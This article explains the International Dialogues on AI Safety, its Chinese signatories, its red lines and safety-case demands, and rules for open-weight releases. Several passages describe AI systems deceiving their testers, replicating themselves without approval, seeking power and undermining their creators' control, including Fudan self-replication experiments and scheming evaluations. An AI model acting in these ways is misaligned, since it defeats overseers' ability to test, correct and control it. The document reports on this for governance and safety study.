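# What Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety ask of AI developers

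## The dialogues and the Chinese scientists who sign their statements

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior scientists and governance scholars from China and the West discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, then draft and sign a joint statement on what developers and governments should do to prevent one. Five meetings took place between October 2023 and April 2026. The Chinese signatories include a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and several executives of companies that build large AI models.

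Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the series with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The research non-profit FAR.AI wrote in its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), that they aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and lay a basis for further cooperation. FAR.AI ran the first meeting with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation, which holds conferences near Oxford.

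Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, went on to found the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum began as a project sponsored by FAR.AI and moved towards independence in the second half of 2024. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, as FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* notes.

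Such meetings have a precedent in track II diplomacy, unofficial talks between people who have no authority to negotiate for their governments. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, drew on research about these talks to advise organisers of AI safety meetings. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conference, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to Pugwash, which it credits with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. (Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted one of the IDAIS meetings.) IDAIS resembles Pugwash more in method than in record, since Pugwash had decades to influence treaties and IDAIS has had about three years.

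### From discussion to signed statement

| Meeting | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Deception by AI systems and loss of human control |
| London | April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

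The Beijing meeting followed the usual procedure. On the first day the scientists presented their research agendas, discussed possible forms of regulation, and agreed on a consensus statement. On the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names one of those executives, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese model developer 01.AI.

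In Venice, the participants also worked on their statement first, spending half the event on it before presenting it, this time to policy experts who included former heads of state, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who joined for the policy discussions, also signed the statement. In Shanghai, the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives after their technical discussions.

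Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants in the London meeting drafted and signed the declaration within three days. It mentions no session with officials. The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Two of the meetings took place shortly before large government events. The Ditchley Park meeting was held in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) followed on 31 October, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Shanghai meeting ended on 25 July 2025. Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition* reports that the World AI Conference, China's flagship AI event, opened in the same city the next day with remarks by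 Premier Li Qiang. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose founder signed the Shanghai statement. The timing gave the scientists a new statement to show officials who were about to discuss the same subject.

It is harder to establish how much the officials use these texts. The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but they name no official or ministry. After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, had used the results of IDAIS as a reference in forming policy and regulation. Zhang is well placed to know, but he was describing a project he helped found, and he cited no specific rule that came out of it.

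The statements appear in English and Chinese. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London text in both languages and labels the Chinese version an official translation. The two versions match closely but differ slightly in strength. The English reads "some damage is now likely", while the Chinese is closer to "some degree of damage is now hard to avoid".

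### The vocabulary of the statements

A *frontier developer* is a company or laboratory that builds AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The statements address these developers in general. The London text assigns the US and China a particular responsibility for coordination but names no company in either country. To learn what the Chinese signatories expect of a specific company, such as ByteDance, a reader has to infer it from the demands on all frontier developers or look at what signatories have said individually.

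Scientists' own remarks can differ from the joint statements they sign. In June 2025 Yao warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", a remark that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes in a collection of Chinese statements on AI risk. He was speaking of future models, but the joint statement he signed in Shanghai a month later went further, attributing to some existing systems both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

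A *red line* is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should have. The Beijing statement's examples include copying itself autonomously and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. An *early-warning threshold* is a level of capability below a red line. When a model reaches it, the developer faces stricter testing and must offer stronger proof of safety.

That proof can take the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to train further or deploy. A safety case requires more than test results. If a model fails to produce instructions for a weapon in a hundred trials, the developer still has to explain why those trials would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

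An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can later withdraw the model or add a safeguard. Once it has published them, it cannot recall the copies, which is why the London statement describes frontier open-weight releases as irreversible.

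### Scientists with a line to companies and the state

Most of the signatures can be checked against two lists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a mirrored copy of the organisers' website, lists the signatories of each of the first four statements. FAR.AI's page is arranged by person and marks the meetings at which each one signed, but its marks for Shanghai are plainly incomplete. Tsinghua University's report names Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell among the many researchers who signed the London statement. No other Chinese signatures on it are confirmed here.

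Andrew Yao (姚期智) signed all five statements. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of its College of AI. He heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the 2025 meeting. The Safe AI Forum stays in contact between meetings. In March 2026, Heide led a delegation to Yao's college to discuss AI safety.

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) has the closest past tie to industry among the founders. He was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company that also develops AI models, before he became the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He signed the Ditchley Park, Beijing, Shanghai and London statements.

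It is unclear whether Zhang signed the Venice statement. FAR.AI's page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks him as a signatory, but the list on the IDAIS site omits him, although both say he took part. The two sources disagree in the same way about Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. FAR.AI's marks could be wrong, or the IDAIS list could be incomplete.

Xue Lan (薛澜), whose background is in public policy, is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua and heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. At the end of April 2026, he also spoke at a Capitol Hill meeting on existential risks from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened, according to Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

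Fu Ying (傅莹) signed the same three statements as Xue. The lists give no post for her, but she is a well-known Chinese diplomat who served as vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to the United Kingdom. She has government experience that the computer scientists lack. She no longer holds those offices, so her signature does not commit any ministry to the statements.

Zeng Yi (曾毅) directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research academy. The lists also identify him as a member of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, and in July 2023 he briefed the UN Security Council on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. A joint statement by the research network AIR Net (2025) also lists him as director of the Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance. Zeng signed at Ditchley Park, in Beijing and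 in Venice, but he is not on the Shanghai list.

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) signed the same three statements as Zeng. He is the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed institute that builds its own models. The academy's chairman, Huang Tiejun, also signed in Beijing, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan, signed in both Beijing and Venice.

Several of these people helped bring AI safety into Chinese policy discussion before or alongside IDAIS. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in the subject to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and argues that invitations to international forums such as the Bletchley summit helped legitimise it as a possible policy priority. Yao, Xue and Zeng are now among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-backed network of institutions. Their positions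 help them get heard by officials but don't give them the power to regulate companies.

### Signatories from Chinese companies

Nobody listed for Ditchley Park held a current post at a Chinese AI company. That changed in Beijing, where 13 of the 24 people on the IDAIS list came from the Chinese side, against four of 19 at the first meeting. Three of the 13 worked at AI companies:

- Zhang Peng (张鹏), founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, a developer of large language models now also known as Z.ai.
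- Li Hang (李航), head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a large developer of AI models.
- Tian Tian (田天), chief executive of RealAI, which specialises in AI security.

The investor Edward Tian Suning, founder of China Broadband Capital and chairman of the software company AsiaInfo, also signed in Beijing.

Tang Jie (唐杰), Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, was the only signatory in Venice with a post at a Chinese AI company. Two senior people from Zhipu have therefore signed two different statements. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists Tang, as founder of Z.ai, among the first to sign a separate appeal for red lines.

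The Shanghai list includes Tian Tian again and Zhu Yibo (朱亦博), a co-founder of the model developer StepFun. The evidence for these two signatures is weaker than for the others because the mirrored list is the only source for them, while FAR.AI's page confirms Zhang Peng, Li Hang and Tian Tian for Beijing and Tang Jie for Venice. The Shanghai list also includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that helps run Chinese companies' safety commitments.

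The signatories represent little of China's AI industry. None of the four lists identifies anyone as currently working at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Moonshot, all of which develop large models. Some executives from Chinese companies heard the statements at the meetings but did not sign them, and their attendance is not evidence that they agreed. The organisers name Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent participant in the 2025 meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not on the list of signatories.

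A senior employee's signature did not make the company a party to the statement. The lists print employers beside signatories' names as titles and record no corporate signatures. How much a signature reveals about a company also depends on the signatory's job. Zhang Peng runs Zhipu and could change its practices, so his support for the Beijing red lines is some evidence of what its leadership thought in March 2024. Li Hang led research at ByteDance, a much larger company, so his signature reveals less about its plans. Neither signature is a voluntary commitment, which is a company's own public promise to act in a certain way. The same is true of Western companies. Anthropic took on no obligation when its employee Sam Bowman signed in Venice and Shanghai.

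## Red lines and the developer's duty to prove a system safe

The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023 recommended red lines that, if crossed, would require a developer to shut down the system and every copy of it. Their text, known as the Oxford statement (IDAIS, 2023), did not define the lines. Five months later, the Beijing signatories defined five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They called the list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it at later meetings.

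| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction"; or breach the biological or chemical weapons convention |
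| Cyberattacks | "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines |

Under the red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception, no system should be "able to" do these things, even if it never does them. The red line on power seeking forbids actions rather than the ability to take them. This difference in wording later affected how researchers could interpret their test results.

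Copying is probably the easiest to test. Researchers give a model access to a computer and check whether it makes a working copy of itself. The same red line covers a system that creates new AI systems at least as capable as itself, so a developer could let a model write training code for its successor only if a person approved the work and took part in it. Testing for that kind of self-improvement takes longer and costs more because someone has to train the successor and measure its abilities.

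Testers can also measure hacking ability by having a model attack a simulated network, but they have to estimate the financial damage because a simulated theft causes no real loss. The word "autonomously" excludes attacks that a person directs throughout, even if that person could not have carried them out alone.

The red line on weapons depends on the word "substantially". A tester can give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Somebody still has to decide how large a difference counts as substantial, and for whom, since a model might help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all. The reference to the conventions is also imprecise, because those treaties bind states. The signatories presumably meant that no system should help anyone do what the treaties prohibit.

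"Unduly" is harder still, because an AI agent can gain power just by doing its job. An agent that runs an online shop, for example, needs a bank account, passwords and some authority over suppliers. A tester could catch crude cases by checking whether the agent takes permissions that the job does not require. But this check would not settle how much influence a system should have when its owner has asked it to win market share or change public opinion.

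If a model can deceive its testers, passing a test for a dangerous ability, such as designing a weapon, is weak evidence that it lacks that ability. Zhang Ya-Qin has called for continued investment in research to define red lines, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

### Who has to prove what

All four statements from 2023 to 2025 require the developer to prove that a system is safe. If nobody knows whether a new model can help design a pathogen, the company can't release it until it has proved the model safe, whereas it could release the model if the regulator had to prove danger before acting. The statements differ in how much proof they require and who judges it.

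IDAIS's Oxford statement says developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross red lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. The training requirement matters because a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company, or thieves could steal it, before any release.

The Beijing signatories put "the onus" on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. They gave rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of acceptable evidence. They joined these with "or", so good test results alone might be enough. They did not say when developers must produce the evidence or who decides whether it is convincing.

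Six months later, the Venice signatories raised the standard. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee the safety of advanced systems. The signatories said developers of such systems should submit a high-confidence safety case, meaning a quantitative analysis that could convince the scientific community. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case should also cover the developer's organisation, including staff incentives and lines of accountability. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and monitoring would continue after release.

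The heaviest Venice demands apply only above early-warning thresholds, so most developers do not face them. The thresholds therefore determine which developers are covered, but the statement gives no values for them. A year later, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Robert Trager and Karine Perset, who co-wrote the survey, have also signed IDAIS statements.

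The Shanghai statement of July 2025, prompted by signs of deception in existing systems, again asked developers for safety assurance. The organisers' summary in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists rigorous safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and monitoring before and after deployment. The summary does not mention a quantitative safety case. *WAIC 2025*, a self-published article on the Chinese portal NetEase, adds third-party assessments, the ability to switch a system off at any time, and mandatory disclosure of risks. These details fit the earlier statements, but the article is a weak source for exact terms.

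The Shanghai signatories also asked for global, verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Concordia AI calls these behavioural red lines, and the organisers describe them as lines around actions that AI must never take. This is narrower than the Beijing ban on certain abilities. 古雨 (Gu Yu, 2025) drew a different contrast in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In that account, the Beijing text concentrated on defining and governing risks and preventing misuse, while the Shanghai text concentrated on keeping general-purpose systems aligned and under human control. The third Shanghai demand, for "safe-by-design" systems, follows from that focus. Developers would build such systems to be safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later.

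### A model crosses a threshold

In this hypothetical example, a Chinese developer called Yunhe is training its strongest model yet. China has adopted the demands of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements and set an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches by completing five of the ten stages of a break-in at a simulated bank. Yunhe and the threshold are invented, and the order of steps in the example is a reconstruction from the three statements.

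1. Yunhe registers the training run with the Chinese authorities, because the run uses more computing power than the law allows without registration. The Beijing signatories wanted registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The authorities could therefore block the model later. Whether they could refuse to register it is left open.

2. Yunhe tests the model during training, as the state requires. The model completes six stages of the break-in. Nobody has refused anything yet, but Yunhe can no longer rely on test results alone.

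3. Yunhe writes a safety case. It argues that, with identity checks on users and a filter for attack requests, fewer than one request in a million would lead to a serious attack. It has to support that figure and explain, for instance, whether its head of safety can delay a launch. Yunhe's managers can refuse to go on at this point, by abandoning the model.

4. Independent auditors examine the claims before deployment. They need access to Yunhe's staff, systems and records. They can refuse to confirm what Yunhe says, although the Venice statement gives them no veto over the release.

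5. Independent experts decide whether to approve the safety case. If they refuse, Yunhe must stop further training as well as postpone the release. The Venice signatories wrote only that states "could require" this approval, so a state could adopt the rest of the scheme without it. The Oxford statement would leave the decision to the regulator.

6. The experts approve, and Yunhe releases the model. It runs automated checks on the model's behaviour and reports incidents to a central database. The state has to make sure that this monitoring is adequate, and the authorities can use their powers from the registration stage to stop further distribution.

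7. A customer connects the model to a live payment network, a use that the safety case did not cover. An automated check detects this and shuts the model down. If the model had crossed a red line, the Oxford statement would require the immediate termination of all copies, and neither Yunhe nor the customer could refuse.

Foreign governments could also refuse Yunhe access to their markets, even after it had passed every step at home. Under IDAIS's Beijing statement, access to global markets should depend on whether an international audit finds that a country's regulations meet international standards. If China's rules failed that audit, Yunhe could lose foreign customers.

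No company wants to show its model's weights or trade secrets to auditors who might pass them on. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong proposes that scientists from China, the US and elsewhere work out how to run independent checks without exposing either. The Venice signatories wanted research on the same problem, including audit trails in software and checking mechanisms built into AI chips. They hoped states would eventually be able to verify one another's claims as well as companies'.

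### Duties of companies and duties of states

The texts place only some of these duties directly on developers. Developers must show that their systems will not cross red lines, and above a threshold they must submit a safety case. Most of the rest depends on governments, which have to create the registers, make testing and audits compulsory, decide whether to require expert approval, and preserve the ability to shut systems down. The Oxford signatories also wanted governments to require developers to share risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave. The Venice signatories suggested that states give individual engineers a duty to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers.

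AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, classifies the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements as applying mainly to governments rather than the private sector. That seems right, because a developer can write a safety case without a law, but it can't prove safety to a regulator's satisfaction unless a regulator has the power to reject its case. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has made a similar point about companies' own scaling policies, which tie stricter safeguards to more capable models. According to *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*, Iliadis argued that such policies "fall short for real enforcement" and that the world eventually needs an independent institution to enforce red lines.

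No statement singles out Chinese companies, so Alibaba and DeepSeek would have to provide the same proof of safety as OpenAI and Google. Developers would give this proof to their domestic authorities, so Chinese regulators would in practice decide how strictly Chinese companies had to meet the demands.

### Two Chinese attempts to test the lines

Nine months after the Beijing meeting, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the replication line and concluded that AI had already crossed it. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems could copy themselves. One ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both in versions with about 70 billion parameters. The IDAIS site lists the lead author, Pan Xudong, as a signatory of the following year's Shanghai statement.

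Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the work to 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025). Eleven of the systems copied themselves in several hundred trials. Some of these ran on models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. More capable models generally did better, so the researchers had reason to expect the number of successful systems to rise.

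These findings are in tension with the ratings of two American companies, OpenAI and Google, which had given their o1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. Pan and colleagues said they followed the companies' methodology and found that weaker models could copy themselves. They did not show that the two companies had misjudged their own models, which are different systems. But if a weaker model can copy itself, a low rating for a stronger one needs an explanation.

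A second Chinese group reached a more reassuring verdict. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as state-backed, wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI and published it in July 2025. The framework sets a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, below each red line. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line:

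| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |

The laboratory also covered biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, and collusion between AI systems. Its seven areas overlap with most of the Beijing list, but none is named for power seeking, the red line whose wording is hardest to test. The Beijing list has no direct counterpart to persuasion or collusion.

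One group found that systems had crossed the replication line, and a few months later the other found that no model had. The difference may come partly from the choice of models, but probably more from what each group counted as crossing the line. Pan and colleagues counted a successful copy as crossing it. The laboratory considers a model's abilities, the setting in which it operates and the source of the threat, and it has a yellow zone for worrying results that fall short of a red line.

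The Beijing wording favours Pan and colleagues, because it forbids the ability to replicate. The laboratory could answer that the ban applies to copying without human approval, and that researchers who set up a replication experiment have in some sense approved it. Concordia AI's account of the Shanghai statement suggests that the line covers only behaviour. If so, a copy made in a laboratory shows only that a model could cross the line. Pan signed the Shanghai statement, and so did three people on the other side of this disagreement, Concordia AI's Brian Tse and two of the laboratory's research scientists. A regulator applying the replication line would have to choose between their readings.

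Shanghai AI Lab updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses more complex hacking scenarios and examines whether AI agents change for the worse as they add to their own memory and tools. It also proposes and tests ways to reduce the risks, which brings it a little closer to what a safety case requires. It covers five areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. Concordia AI has since worked on a framework with a developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists three people from Z.ai, Zhang Peng's company, among its contributors.

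### The safety case nobody can yet write

Both Chinese projects looked for dangerous abilities. Finding few or none does not show that a system is safe, a distinction ITU also draws in criticising the tests that companies run on their own models. The Venice signatories asked developers to show that their systems are safe, and to express the result in numbers. A serious objection is that no developer knows how to do this.

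Yunhe's claim about one request in a million shows why. If a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 per cent. Yunhe would need about three million trials without a failure to support its figure by testing alone.

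Even three million trials would not be enough unless they resembled real use and the model behaved the same way in both. Attackers look for unusual requests that testers missed, and a deceptive model might behave well because it recognised the test. Engineers who write safety cases for nuclear plants can use known failure rates for pumps and valves, and physical theory that explains how they fail. AI developers have little comparable data or theory. The Venice signatories acknowledged that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control such systems.

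Stuart Russell, one of the founders of IDAIS, has answered this kind of objection. He was speaking about global red lines, but his reasoning also applies to the Venice safety case. Developers "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", he told reporters, according to *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work.) He compared them to nuclear developers, who did not build power plants until they had some idea how to stop them exploding. On this view, developers should wait because nobody can yet write the safety case, and the demand works as intended if it delays a system until someone can.

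The answer is consistent, but it makes the Venice demand much stronger than it first appears. A requirement that nobody can meet is in effect a moratorium on models above an early-warning threshold, though the statement does not use that word. It also puts any company that waits at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on, which helps explain why the signatories wanted to tie market access to common standards. How many models would have to wait depends on where governments set the thresholds. If the thresholds were high, companies could continue much as before, but thresholds near the abilities that Pan and colleagues reported would already cover some models that people can run at home.

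## Safety budgets and limits on releasing models

Developers need funded research to write convincing safety cases. In IDAIS's Oxford statement, signatories asked leading AI developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety. They wanted government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. IDAIS's Beijing statement repeats the figure for government funders and for AI developers in general, not only the leading ones.

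A week before the Oxford statement came out, Insurance Journal (2023) reported on a paper in which three Turing Award winners and other researchers also recommended spending a third, but on "safety and ethical use", which is a broader category than the statement's.

Zhang Ya-Qin, who signed both statements, has also proposed a much smaller share. At a forum Concordia AI hosted in Shanghai in July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, he suggested giving 10 per cent of AI research and development efforts to safety and security (Concordia AI, 2024). He may have thought 10 per cent more realistic for companies, or he may have meant staff time as well as money. At the same forum, Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one third, and Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said his laboratory aims to advance capabilities and safety at a ratio of about one to one.

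For a company with an AI research budget of 1 billion yuan, the proposals work out as follows:

| Proposal | Safety | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's 10 per cent | 100 million yuan | 900 million yuan |
| One third (Oxford and Beijing) | about 333 million yuan | about 667 million yuan |
| One to one, if applied to money | 500 million yuan | 500 million yuan |

These sums mean little without a definition of safety work. Suppose the company spends 20 million yuan on testing for dangerous abilities and studying how to keep models under human control, 90 million on content filters, data protection and server security, and 230 million on training its models to follow instructions and make fewer mistakes. If only the tests and control research count, its safety share is 2 per cent. If the filters, data protection and security also count, the same spending gives a share of 11 per cent,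 which satisfies Zhang. If the instruction training counts too, the share is 34 per cent, which meets the Oxford demand.

The broad reading is easier in Chinese, because *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Some work is also hard to classify in any language. Reducing a model's errors, for example, makes it both safer to rely on and easier to sell. The Beijing developer Moonshot AI reported that its newest model made false claims 8.3 per cent of the time on a stress test, down from 23.4 per cent for the previous one (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

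No Chinese developer appears to have published the share of its spending that goes to safety, however defined. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company meets the 10 per cent figure, let alone one third. Governments would need an accounting standard before they could enforce either.

### What the London signatories want before a release

In April 2026, the London signatories called for "sustained investment" but did not specify a share of spending. They focused on what developers should do before and after releasing a model, and addressed cyberattacks and biological misuse separately.

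For cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability, but they gave no values for them. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before deployment, and its developer would delay the wider release to give people time to assess the risk and repair vulnerable software. Meanwhile, developers would give "validated defenders" early access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had the model. For the models best at hacking, developers would also check users' identities and monitor for misuse, with safeguards for privacy.

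For biology, they asked developers to combine several safeguards. Developers of open-weight models should filter dangerous biological knowledge out of pre-training data, the text a model first learns from. Until society has better defences, only vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets. The signatories also proposed tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, under which laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous pathogens. Authorities would get early access to high-risk models so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

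The signatories wanted the cyber thresholds fixed in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They did not explain the choice at length, but the likely reason is that a company that waits can lose business to rivals that do not. A company bound only by its own promise can drop it when competition becomes intense. A legal duty would bind its rivals too and give someone the power to enforce it. However, "compact" is vague. It could mean a statute, a contract between a government and its companies, or an agreement between states, and only the last would cover rivals abroad.

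The Chinese text printed by Tsinghua University does not settle the matter. It uses 法律契约, which is closer to "legal contract". Otherwise the two versions impose the same duties. Both say that developers "should" (应) test, delay, check identities and filter, and both only welcome cooperation with the police. The English says filtering "may meaningfully slow proliferation", while the Chinese says more confidently that it can effectively do so. The English puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which looks like a translation error.

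### Why open weights matter most for Chinese developers

Several of the London demands assume that the developer still controls the model, which is no longer true once it has published the weights.

| Demand | Model on the company's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and delay | The company can test again later and withdraw the model | Both must happen before publication |
| Early access for defenders | Possible before a wider release | Gives a head start only before publication |
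| Identity checks | The company can check every user | Nobody has to check users who run their own copy |
| Misuse monitoring | The company can see requests | The company cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
| Filtering of training data | Works alongside the other safeguards | Stays with every copy, but further training may restore what was removed |

These limits affect Chinese companies most because they make the leading open-weight models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had overtaken models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on an independent index. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), it was still the leading open-weight model on 3 December, about three months behind the best closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had put the gap between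 open-weight and closed models at less than a year.

Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, so a company may be unable to serve everyone who wants its model. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that open release still lets such a company gain influence, because others run the model on their own hardware. The company can also sell subscriptions and access to its own servers. A rule that delayed open-weight releases would therefore hurt a company like Moonshot more than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leading models are closed.

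### Moonshot filters Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026, six months after the London meeting, and customers could use it immediately. The company published the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. That is far too large for a home computer, but a criminal group could rent the hardware or find a hosting company that does little to check its customers.

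During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both, kept general coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained with both left in.

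The comparison used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version on 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3 per cent, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on 85.7 per cent.

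Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the published model is still much better at this kind of attack than the one it replaced. Without filtering, the score would have risen by about 57 points, and filtering reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing its model with closed ones. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A London threshold would apply to a model whatever its rivals could do, whereas Moonshot's limit rises whenever a closed model improves. A weaker open model also isn't necessarily as safe as a closed one, because the closed model's developer can still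 block users and watch for attacks.

Moonshot did the only cyber testing known to have preceded the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. Outsiders could try the model on the company's servers for 12 days before the weights were released, but nobody outside Moonshot is known to have had the power to delay the release. There is no sign that an agreed threshold determined the length of this period, or that verified defenders got the model first.

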